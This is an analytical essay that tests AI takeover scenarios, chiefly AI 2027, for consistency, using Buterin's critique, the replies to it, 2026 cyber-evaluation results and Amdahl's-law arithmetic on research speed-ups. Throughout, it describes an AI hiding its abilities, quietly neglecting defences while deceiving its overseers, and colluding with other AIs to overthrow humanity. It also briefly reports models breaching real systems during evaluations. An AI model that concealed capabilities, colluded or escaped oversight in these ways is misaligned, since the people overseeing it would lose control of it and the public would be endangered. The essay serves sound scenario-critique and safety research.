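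Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that regulators respond to what they know about an AI, and that Sable hides its abilities, which is why it leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved. The matrix would then need a sixth dimension for how much people know about the AI's abilities, and this dimension would account for most of the influence on regulators and investigators. The two sides would also have to agree on a score for how well a very capable AI could hide its abilities.

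## Whether defenders and rivals share in the progress

In the invented matrix, the scenario with a brilliant but socially inept AI could pass the consistency test only if the AI's great research ability did nothing to improve the world's defences. Authors can easily assume this without noticing. For example, a scenario might have an AI that designs new medicines and breaks codes by 2029, while the hospitals, banks and rival laboratories it faces still work as they did when the scenario was written.

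This check starts from the table of required abilities. For each ability an actor gains, the reader lists who else would have it by that date, including customers who rent the same AI, the closest rival company and governments that could demand access. The reader then checks whether each of them behaves as if they had the ability in the next scene where they appear. If they don't, the author should explain why, because the possible explanations involve very different assumptions. For example, the banks that rented the same AI that broke into them may never have used it to test their own systems. They may have found the flaws but run out of time to fix them, or the AI may have found the flaws and not reported them.

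### Buterin's complaint about *AI 2027*

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the scenario's leading AI gains "godlike" economic and destructive powers while everyone else's ability to produce things and defend themselves stays roughly the same. He calls this incompatible with the scenario's own infographic. In the ending where the AI kills everyone, the infographic shows cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, a year before the killing.

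Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than the scenario does, but he sets aside that dispute and the question of whether such an AI would be dangerous by default. Instead, he tests the scenario's consistency by accepting the technology it describes and asking why only one side has it.

Buterin's best argument is about speed. In the story, the leading AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels in about three months. If that is possible, he argues, the world's second-strongest AI can put some sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by the same date. An author who has the factories built quickly but the filters installed slowly has to explain who controls the builders.

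### The arithmetic of an epidemic

The AI in that ending kills most people with engineered diseases. Buterin lists defences that people were already developing in 2025, such as better ventilation, air filters, ultraviolet lamps, and sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses or show people within hours that they are infected. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by 3, and a stronger immune response in the airways by 1.5. He estimates that together these would cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20, enough to stop every existing airborne disease, "even measles".

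The three factors multiply to 18. By the usual estimate, each measles case infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. At the upper end, an 18-fold reduction leaves each case infecting one other person, so the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. A 10-fold reduction, the bottom of Buterin's range, would leave each case infecting 1.2 to 1.8 others, and measles would still spread.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures work independently. Suppose each case infects 3 people at home and 15 elsewhere. Cleaner air in public buildings could cut the 15 to 1.5, which reduces the total from 18 to 4.5 and gives Buterin's factor of 4. Quarantine could cut the 15 to 3, which reduces the total to 6 and gives his factor of 3. But neither measure reduces infections at home, so the two together leave 3.3 infections instead of the 1.5 that multiplication predicts. The immune boost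 lowers this only to 2.2.

Adoption matters about as much. If each measure works in 80% of the situations where someone might catch the disease, the three factors fall to roughly 2.5, 2.1 and 1.4, and each case infects about 2.5 others.

These would still be very large improvements. Starting from a single case, the fifth round of infections would reach about 1.9 million people if each case infected 18 others, and about 50 if each infected 2.2. Buterin says his numbers are far from the theoretical best. But an engineered disease could be more contagious than measles.

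Buterin expects any such war to be extremely dangerous and doesn't claim that people would win, but he thinks a high chance of the attack partly failing would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Deterrence depends on the AI's motives as well as everyone's abilities. An AI that expects its makers to replace it next month has much less to lose from a failed attack than one that is doing well and can wait.

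### Computers and persuasion

Buterin admits he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He thinks an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws in the short term, but that once such tools are public, developers would run them before releasing their software and find the flaws first. He expects some bugs to survive because human intentions are complicated, and others because companies would rather add features than fix unimportant parts. He doesn't think either reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but that part is fairly weak because he took it from a survey compiled by an AI research tool.

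Buterin has a better argument from the scenario's own premises. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write secure code, Buterin writes, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario describes. This seems right about the copies' ability, but it leaves open whether they would be inclined to write secure code for people.

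Buterin proposes defending against superhuman persuasion with an AI that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person. The persuader would then face a human aided by an AI analyser that is only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He concedes that it would be very difficult to get one to everybody on the scenario's schedule, but thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have them.

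Buterin acknowledges that all of these defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack and disable everyone's defences at once. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

### What the replies change

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that he didn't see the contradiction. He imagined that the leading companies absorb, join or crush their competitors during 2028, and that the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent then develop nearly all of the advanced technology, working together towards goals their makers never intended. As far as he remembered, the published story didn't address this either way.

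This reply removes the inconsistency. If the same AIs decide what gets invented, the world can have a cure for ageing and no protection against the next epidemic. Kokotajlo and Buterin also agree on more than they seem to. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up at all, and Kokotajlo is describing such a world. But the story now relies on an unstated assumption about concentrated power, which needs its own justification.

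Part of that defence concerns the size of the lead. Kokotajlo thinks that a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson replied in the same thread that big physical projects take years to roll out, so six months shouldn't matter much. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast about global problems, that the importance of a lead depends on whether growth is faster than exponential. If every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and a follower stays constant, but if growth is faster than that, the ratio widens.

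Suppose the leader's ability doubles in six months, again in the next three months, and again in the next six weeks, and a rival follows the same path three months later. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival after the first doubling, twice as capable after the second and 2.8 times as capable after the third. Accelerating growth can therefore leave rivals further and further behind even if no one holds them back. This supports Kokotajlo, provided AI research accelerates as it does in the story.

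However, Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, and his group's 2026 variant of the scenario has two rivals only one month behind. If leads are that short, the scenario depends more on another of his assumptions, that none of the rival AIs would side with people. He expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months, so the companies near the front would be those that hadn't done it.

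Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why the AIs wouldn't make a deal with some humans instead, since a single defector could expose all the others, and people can offer terms openly and back them with legal institutions. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people couldn't enforce or verify any deal with a superintelligence. But Davidson pointed out that AIs planning a coup also have trouble trusting each other. Finnveden's best answer was that the AIs could arrange to keep some bargaining power over one another afterwards.

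The claim that the other AIs won't help is consistent with the story, but it replaces one assumption with another. The reader still needs a reason why AIs find it easier to unite with each other than with any group of people. Abram Demski suggested one possible reason. Companies train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so even thousands of companies might produce AIs with the same faults.

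The story also requires people not to notice that the AI is holding defences back. Davidson proposed that OpenBrain ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the ones that mattered, and people wouldn't agree on what the neglect meant. When Finnveden pressed him, he granted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted the AI. The story therefore requires OpenBrain's leaders to misplace their trust, and it describes them doing so.

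Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, made a more general objection in the thread. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps ahead, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by AI. He is surely right that people often leave a possible defence unbuilt. This explains the gap well in a story set over the next few months, but much less well in 2030, after the robots have covered the icecaps, unless the author also assumes that the robots take orders only from the AI. The delay in building defences then matters less than the AI's control of the robots, which Kokotajlo had already assumed.

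An attacker who needs only one success benefits from repeated attempts. With a 10% chance each time, the attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But the attempts aren't independent if the first failure gives the attacker away and everyone prepares for the next attempt. An AI that depends on secrecy has the opposite problem, because investigators have to catch it only once. A scenario therefore has to specify how many attempts the AI gets and what people learn from each.

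Demski's other reply was that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people could think of. This may well be true, but it only defends the prediction of disaster, and the story still needs one complete route to it. Kokotajlo did more to supply one. He said that reality would probably be messier than the story's quick ending, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words, and that he could imagine a war instead. He argued that France might protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to an army of robots built by the two largest economies. That version depends on an industrial and military lead instead of an unstoppable disease, and readers can examine that lead separately.

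Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, running to about 2035, in which the defences work. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say when the loyal analysers would be built, because nobody could build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining whoever tried. The challenge is fair, because a hopeful scenario can misdate defenders' abilities as easily as a frightening one, by placing them too early instead of too late.

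### Attack and defence in 2026

Computer security offers some evidence about how quickly both sides get a new ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved the much harder Zero Energy, whose design Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

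As evidence about whether attackers would beat defenders, the result has the same gap that Buterin found in *AI 2027*, because an AI from late 2026 attacked a network that nobody was actively defending. The test is a sensible way to measure what an attacker can do, but it can't show who would win if the network's owner had the same model. At the median cost of $168 a run, a company could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack a copy of its own network a hundred times for about $16,800, then start fixing the weaknesses it found.

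Defenders may also get the strongest tools first. OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers access to GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI found a smaller gap in later tests, which covered progress up to February 2026, but warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the bigger jumps since then. If the gap is around half a year, defenders have about that long before people who can't get an ability from the leading companies can get it from open models.

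Half a year gives a hospital or a water company little time to strengthen its defences. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" to do so (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an explanation by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, of why defenders can't simply hand the work to AI. An attacking AI gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or doesn't, while a defensive action often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can shut down the company it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to approve each defensive step and take responsibility for it.

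This is a good reason for a scenario to keep defenders behind without assuming that anyone is stupid, but it justifies only slower progress, not a halt. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The victims mostly hadn't applied known fixes, so it is easy to believe a scenario in which some organisations still have old vulnerabilities in 2028, but much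 harder to believe one in which every organisation does.

The discovery of weaknesses in cryptography better tests whether rivals share an ability. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies expect to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

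Two companies made such discoveries within a fairly short time, so a scenario in which only one AI can do this for years would need a special reason. The companies warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Defenders heard about the problem before any known attack because the companies chose to tell them. An AI like Sable would have kept quiet, but the story would then need a reason why no rival found the same weakness and reported it.

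The timing was lucky too. In a comment that Willison (2026) published in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new ones. That helps only if AI doesn't break all of the new ones as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had just reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no system yet in use. When the December weaknesses were announced, a replacement existed but most of the move to it was still to come. A scenario set in mid-2027 could reasonably have some organisations protected and others exposed, and its author should decide which before the attack begins.

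### Brilliant engineers and careless testers

The same check applies to people's competence. Pinker objected that takeover stories feature brilliant engineers who don't test what they build. These traits don't contradict each other, since training a powerful model and containing one are different skills, and often different people's jobs. Whether the combination is credible depends on how real developers behave.

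Their record in 2026 is mixed. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI, a specialist tester, has also published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own routine cyber evaluations.

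So it is quite believable that engineers could build brilliant models and contain them badly. But all of these incidents happened during tests, so Pinker's version, in which nobody tests, looks wrong. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it expanded the testing of its safeguards. An author whose scenario depends on a careless developer should therefore specify what the developer does carelessly. A leak from a badly isolated test has several precedents, but giving an untested system control of a country's power stations would need much more explanation.

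Competition is the usual explanation for why defenders fall behind. They could improve their security but lack the motive. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably already got in. He said the measures that might keep it out would slow the companies down against their competitors. This account is second-hand, and Kokotajlo's own scenario includes such a race. Still, it is much easier to believe that defenders know about a weakness and have a reason to leave it alone than that they never thought of it.

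Weak institutions can also improve, so an author has to explain why a lapse persists, just as they would for an AI's blind spot. By October, AISI had made its test environment more secure and described what work remained. An author who relies on the same kind of leak in a story set in 2028 has to explain why two years of public incidents changed so little. One fix may not be enough, since OpenAI's models rebuilt their channel within days of the company's first repair.

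Risk estimates can depend heavily on this assumption about people. In the thread about Buterin's essay, Finnveden wrote that expecting humans to act rationally and competently would cut the estimated risk of an AI takeover by significantly more than half, but doubted that they would do many of the things that could reduce the risk. Readers who find this too pessimistic can ask for a second estimate that assumes developers and governments will respond to every warning as promptly as they seem to have responded to the one about cryptography.

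## Whether uneven research skills allow the assumed speed

In many scenarios, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The date of every later ability depends on the pace of that research, so the dates are also part of the AI's capability profile. An AI with uneven research skills may be unable to meet those dates. If it writes code a hundred times as fast as people but is no better than they are at choosing experiments, the choice of experiments may slow the rest of the research.

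### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer helps less than people hope, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. The same reasoning applies to a research team. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

With p at 0.8 and s at 100, the overall speedup is 4.8. An infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 5, because a fifth of the work would still take as long as before. If the AI instead helped with 90% of the work at the same hundredfold speed, the overall speedup would be 9.2.

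Real research has more than two parts. With several activities, we divide each one's share of the time by its own speed-up and add up the results. Here is an invented laboratory that starts with 100 days of work:

| Activity | Days without AI | Speed-up | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Watching training runs | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Waiting for experiments to finish | 20 | 1 | 20 |
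| Choosing what to try | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 3.9 | 25.7 |

Making the AI twice as fast at coding and watching would save about eight hours. Halving the wait for experiments would save ten days and raise the overall speed-up to 6.4.

These limits aren't especially reassuring. At 4.8 times the usual speed, five years of research takes just over a year.

### The speed-ups in *AI 2027*

An early critic of *AI 2027* called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, since its largest speed-ups require AI to accelerate nearly every part of research, including the parts it is worst at. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speed of algorithmic progress, which means better methods and not more chips, against what it would be without AI's help. From their figures we can work out the smallest share of the work that AI has to accelerate:

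| Date and system | Speed-up | Share needed if AI is infinitely fast | Share needed if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, Agent-1 | 1.5 | 33% | 34% |
| January 2027, Agent-2 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| March 2027, Agent-3 | 4 | 75% | 76% |
| September 2027, Agent-4 | 50 | 98% | 99% |

The first three rows leave plenty of room for weak skills, but the last leaves almost none. The scenario reaches the last row six months after the third, and in that time the work still done at human speed has to shrink from a quarter of the original total to a fiftieth. A supplement to the scenario gives a speedup of up to 2,000 times for superintelligence. At that speed, at most one hour of a 2,000-hour working year could still take as long as it does now.

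Kokotajlo and colleagues account for bottlenecks. They give Agent-3 only a fourfold speed-up, even though it codes far faster than people, and they say a shortage of computing power for experiments holds Agent-4 back. But to make progress 50 times as fast on the same chips, Agent-4 has to get 50 times as much progress from each hour of computing. Fast thinking alone can't produce that gain, so Agent-4 has to choose much better experiments than people do or learn much more from each one.

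The story is consistent here, since it makes Agent-4 better at research than any human. But the ability to get that much more out of an experiment is much more specific than being a "superhuman researcher", and someone who doubts the date can ask for evidence that anyone could have it.

### Working around a bottleneck

Defenders of fast scenarios reply that the shares in the formula aren't fixed, because people can reorganise the work around the slow tasks or automate those next. If the slow fifth in the first example also became ten times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 4.8 to about 36.

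OpenAI had to reorganise in this way in 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber abilities. In the following week, the computing power going to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers had found other uses for the chips, but this doesn't mean that Astra itself progressed any faster.

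The same report gives a small example of a bottleneck being automated. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell as coding agents (AI systems that do programming tasks) got better at fixing them, and one team stopped holding office hours. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies.

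So the reply is right that bottlenecks move, but moving them takes time. If the scenario's AI has to learn to choose experiments before research can go 50 times as fast, it has to learn this while research is still going 4 times as fast.

A deeper disagreement is over whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. Thomas Kwa of METR has considered the case where it can't and non-coding work is a strict bottleneck on coding, which limits how much coding can speed up. In one commenter's version, non-coding work initially took half of everyone's time, so code output could at most double. If a company's useful code output more than doubled, the bottleneck can't have been that strict. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

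Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress. Anthropic thought the gain would have to be roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. The Redwood writer guesses that speeding up the staff's work fivefold would be enough, and believes the figure in the AI Futures Project's model is about eightfold.

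Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up of labour doubles the speed of progress only if labour accounts for 62.5% of the work, and speeding up labour further could then never make progress more than 2.7 times as fast. If instead labour can partly substitute for computing power, so that every further fivefold increase in labour doubles the speed again, there is no ceiling, and progress could go 25 times as fast with about 1,800 times the labour. The two assumptions differ greatly only after the first doubling, so it is hard to tell them apart using evidence from today's modest speed-ups. An author who needs the larger numbers should therefore say which assumption the story uses.

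### What drives the scenario's dates

*AI 2027* came with a separate forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the forecast's computer model.

The simpler of the model's two methods uses METR's time horizons. It takes the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time, about 15 minutes in early 2025, and projects it forward to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic put the required horizon at a month and a half, and Eli Lifland put it at ten years. Each gave about 40% probability to an "exponential" curve, in which the horizon doubles at a steady rate before accounting for AI's help, and about 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling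 takes 10% less time than the one before.

On the faster curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value. When titotal put 2030 into the equation, the result was a complex number.

The effect on the forecast is easier to see with some examples. These assume a working year of 2,000 hours and leave out any help from AI:

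| Growth in time horizon | Doublings | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, an AI that starts out 60 billion times worse arrives only about 15 months later. A Reddit user tried this 15-nanosecond start in the published simulation, which mixes the curves and adds AI's help. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

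If the AI's starting ability hardly affects the date, the date isn't evidence that the forecasters assessed that ability correctly. The date depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which had no uncertainty attached in the original model. titotal found the arguments for that figure weak. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That is possible, but it doesn't support 10% over other figures. titotal also grants that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the model does stop using it once the AI reaches the required horizon.

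The critique also found two places where the forecast was inconsistent. The first is the model's assumption that AI was already speeding up research by about 10% and that this help would keep growing. Running the same equation backwards to 2022 implies that research had become about 66% faster since then, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain was 3% to 30%. The second is in the forecasters' preferred method, which adds several "gaps" that AI must cross after it masters a set of research tasks. One of the gaps assumed that time horizons would be doubling every three months, but by that point in the simulation, the faster curve already had them doubling in a little over one month.

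Another problem with the preferred method was that its simulation didn't use the write-up's prediction of when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. That prediction came from a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The simulation instead used dates the forecasters supplied themselves, which Lifland said the curve had "informed".

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them. Lifland agreed to delete an argument about how quickly companies release their models, and accepted that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's output. They didn't accept the main criticism, replying that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, that their forecast was still the best available, and that critics should try to produce a better one. At first they wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median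 date significantly, then edited the reply to say that it might.

Lifland had released a revised model shortly before the critique appeared. It treats the 10% as uncertain and predicts the superhuman coder about two years later than before, with a median of 2030 under the preferred method. titotal thought most of the objections still applied, partly because growth in the new version has about a 90% chance of becoming faster than exponential at some point. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028.

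titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and drew six curves that could arguably fit the same data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never. I think this is the critique's strongest point, but it counts against the probability of *AI 2027* more than its consistency. A story set in 2027 needs only one of those curves to be possible. It can't borrow extra credibility from a model whose result depends mostly on which curve the modeller picked.

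### OpenAI's research profile

About nineteen months after the scenario came out, OpenAI published figures on how well its agents do research. The report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it contains these estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help:

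| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

This is the kind of capability profile a scenario needs, and it is quite uneven. The 46% is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it can't be used as p in Amdahl's formula, which is a share of all the work. Using it that way, with s at 100, would make research 1.8 times as fast, but that figure would not be a valid estimate.

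Suppose a team hands agents the tasks that make up a quarter of its working time. The agents finish 46% of them, measured by time, and people do the rest by hand. Giving instructions and checking results takes a tenth of the time people would need to do each task themselves. For work that would take 100 hours without agents, people still spend 75 hours on tasks they never handed over, 13.5 on tasks the agents failed and 2.5 on instructions and checking. That comes to 91 hours, so the team is only 1.1 times as fast. If it handed over 80% of its work with the same success rate, it would be 1.4 times as fast.

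As OpenAI warns about its own comparison, the rates can also rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers learn what to delegate. An agent that fails without help may still be useful. In the first half of the year, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic has published a figure that is closer to the share of work AI does. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. Even if that 26% had taken no time, the remaining 74% would limit the overall speed-up to 1.35 times, by Amdahl's law.

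METR measured a larger speedup than that in an assessment published in November, which The Rundown AI also describes. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI's help probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate may be higher because Claude's share had grown a lot since August, because Claude also saves people time on the work they lead themselves, or because progress on clearly defined tasks outpaced progress on everything else. It is hard to say which of these explains the difference, because METR didn't have a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

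Staff surveys don't settle whether uneven research skills allow the assumed speed. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep AI agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that respondent thinks the remaining 60% with agents would produce at least as much as the whole team without them, a speed-up of 1.67 or more. But in a May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) found a similar survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

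The agents' weakest skills may be ones that OpenAI's success rates don't cover. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced. Researchers told OpenAI that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and complained about the agents' judgement. But by GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was helping to generate key insights. A scenario author who treats research ideas as a lasting human bottleneck would need to explain why that help won't grow.

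Checking results can also become a bottleneck. On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Computers can do much of that checking if the proofs are formal. Most research on AI systems has no equivalent, so a laboratory with a hundred times as many results could need far more people to check them.

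### Evidence that progress has sped up

Pretraining loss is a measure that doesn't depend on tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of these models for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

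At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as five years did at the old one. This is strong evidence against a scenario in which pretraining has stalled. It doesn't show that research is going seven times as fast, because the loss also depends on how much computing power a company uses and when it starts a large training run.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model called Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. Several larger runs followed within months. On this account, ordinary human research had been piling up, and the graph shows when it landed. gw thinks that anyone who credits AI has to rule this out first.

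The timing favours gw, at least for the start of the break. In March, OpenAI's agents finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and people supplied the ideas for GPT-6 Astra later in the year. AI could have contributed much more to the later part of the decline, when the agents were better.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. METR researchers suggested a reason in a note on 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, so a model that predicts text much better might gain less from extra thinking. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives another reason to expect some mismatch. It points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later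 stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

Capabilities have accelerated before without AI doing most of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A scenario author can therefore cite this finding to defend an early date, but needs different evidence, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, to claim that AI caused the acceleration.

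### Checking a date

For each dated milestone in a scenario, a reader can identify the slowest activity that must finish first and check whether the scenario's own capability profile allows it to finish in time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. This is a useful start, but the activities should be narrower, because "research" could include a three-month wait for a training run that a reader would miss.

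A scenario might have three generations of AI, each designed by the one before, trained between January and June. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs, so three in a row would take nine to twelve months even if the design work took only an afternoon. To fit the timeline, the author could make the runs smaller, give the company many more chips, or have the AI improve without starting again from scratch. *AI 2027* does the last of these, since Agent-2 never really finishes training. Each choice adds an assumption to the profile that a critic can examine.

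The slowest activity is often a dull one, such as writing the code that runs many copies of a model efficiently. OpenBrain needs such code by September 2027, when it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4. At OpenAI, agents managed that kind of work without help only a quarter of the time in the autumn of 2026. A scenario based on OpenAI's figures would have to show that skill improving before September 2027 or leave people to do much of the work at human speed. The improvement is easy to believe, given how quickly the other success rates doubled, but the timeline has to include it.

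Hopeful endings also depend on work being finished in time. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the company has to build a safer system before its rivals overtake it, and the slowest step is probably finding out whether the new system is safe. If checking that takes people six months and the story allows three, faster coding won't make up the difference. The scenario then has to let AI do some of the checking and explain why people can trust that AI.
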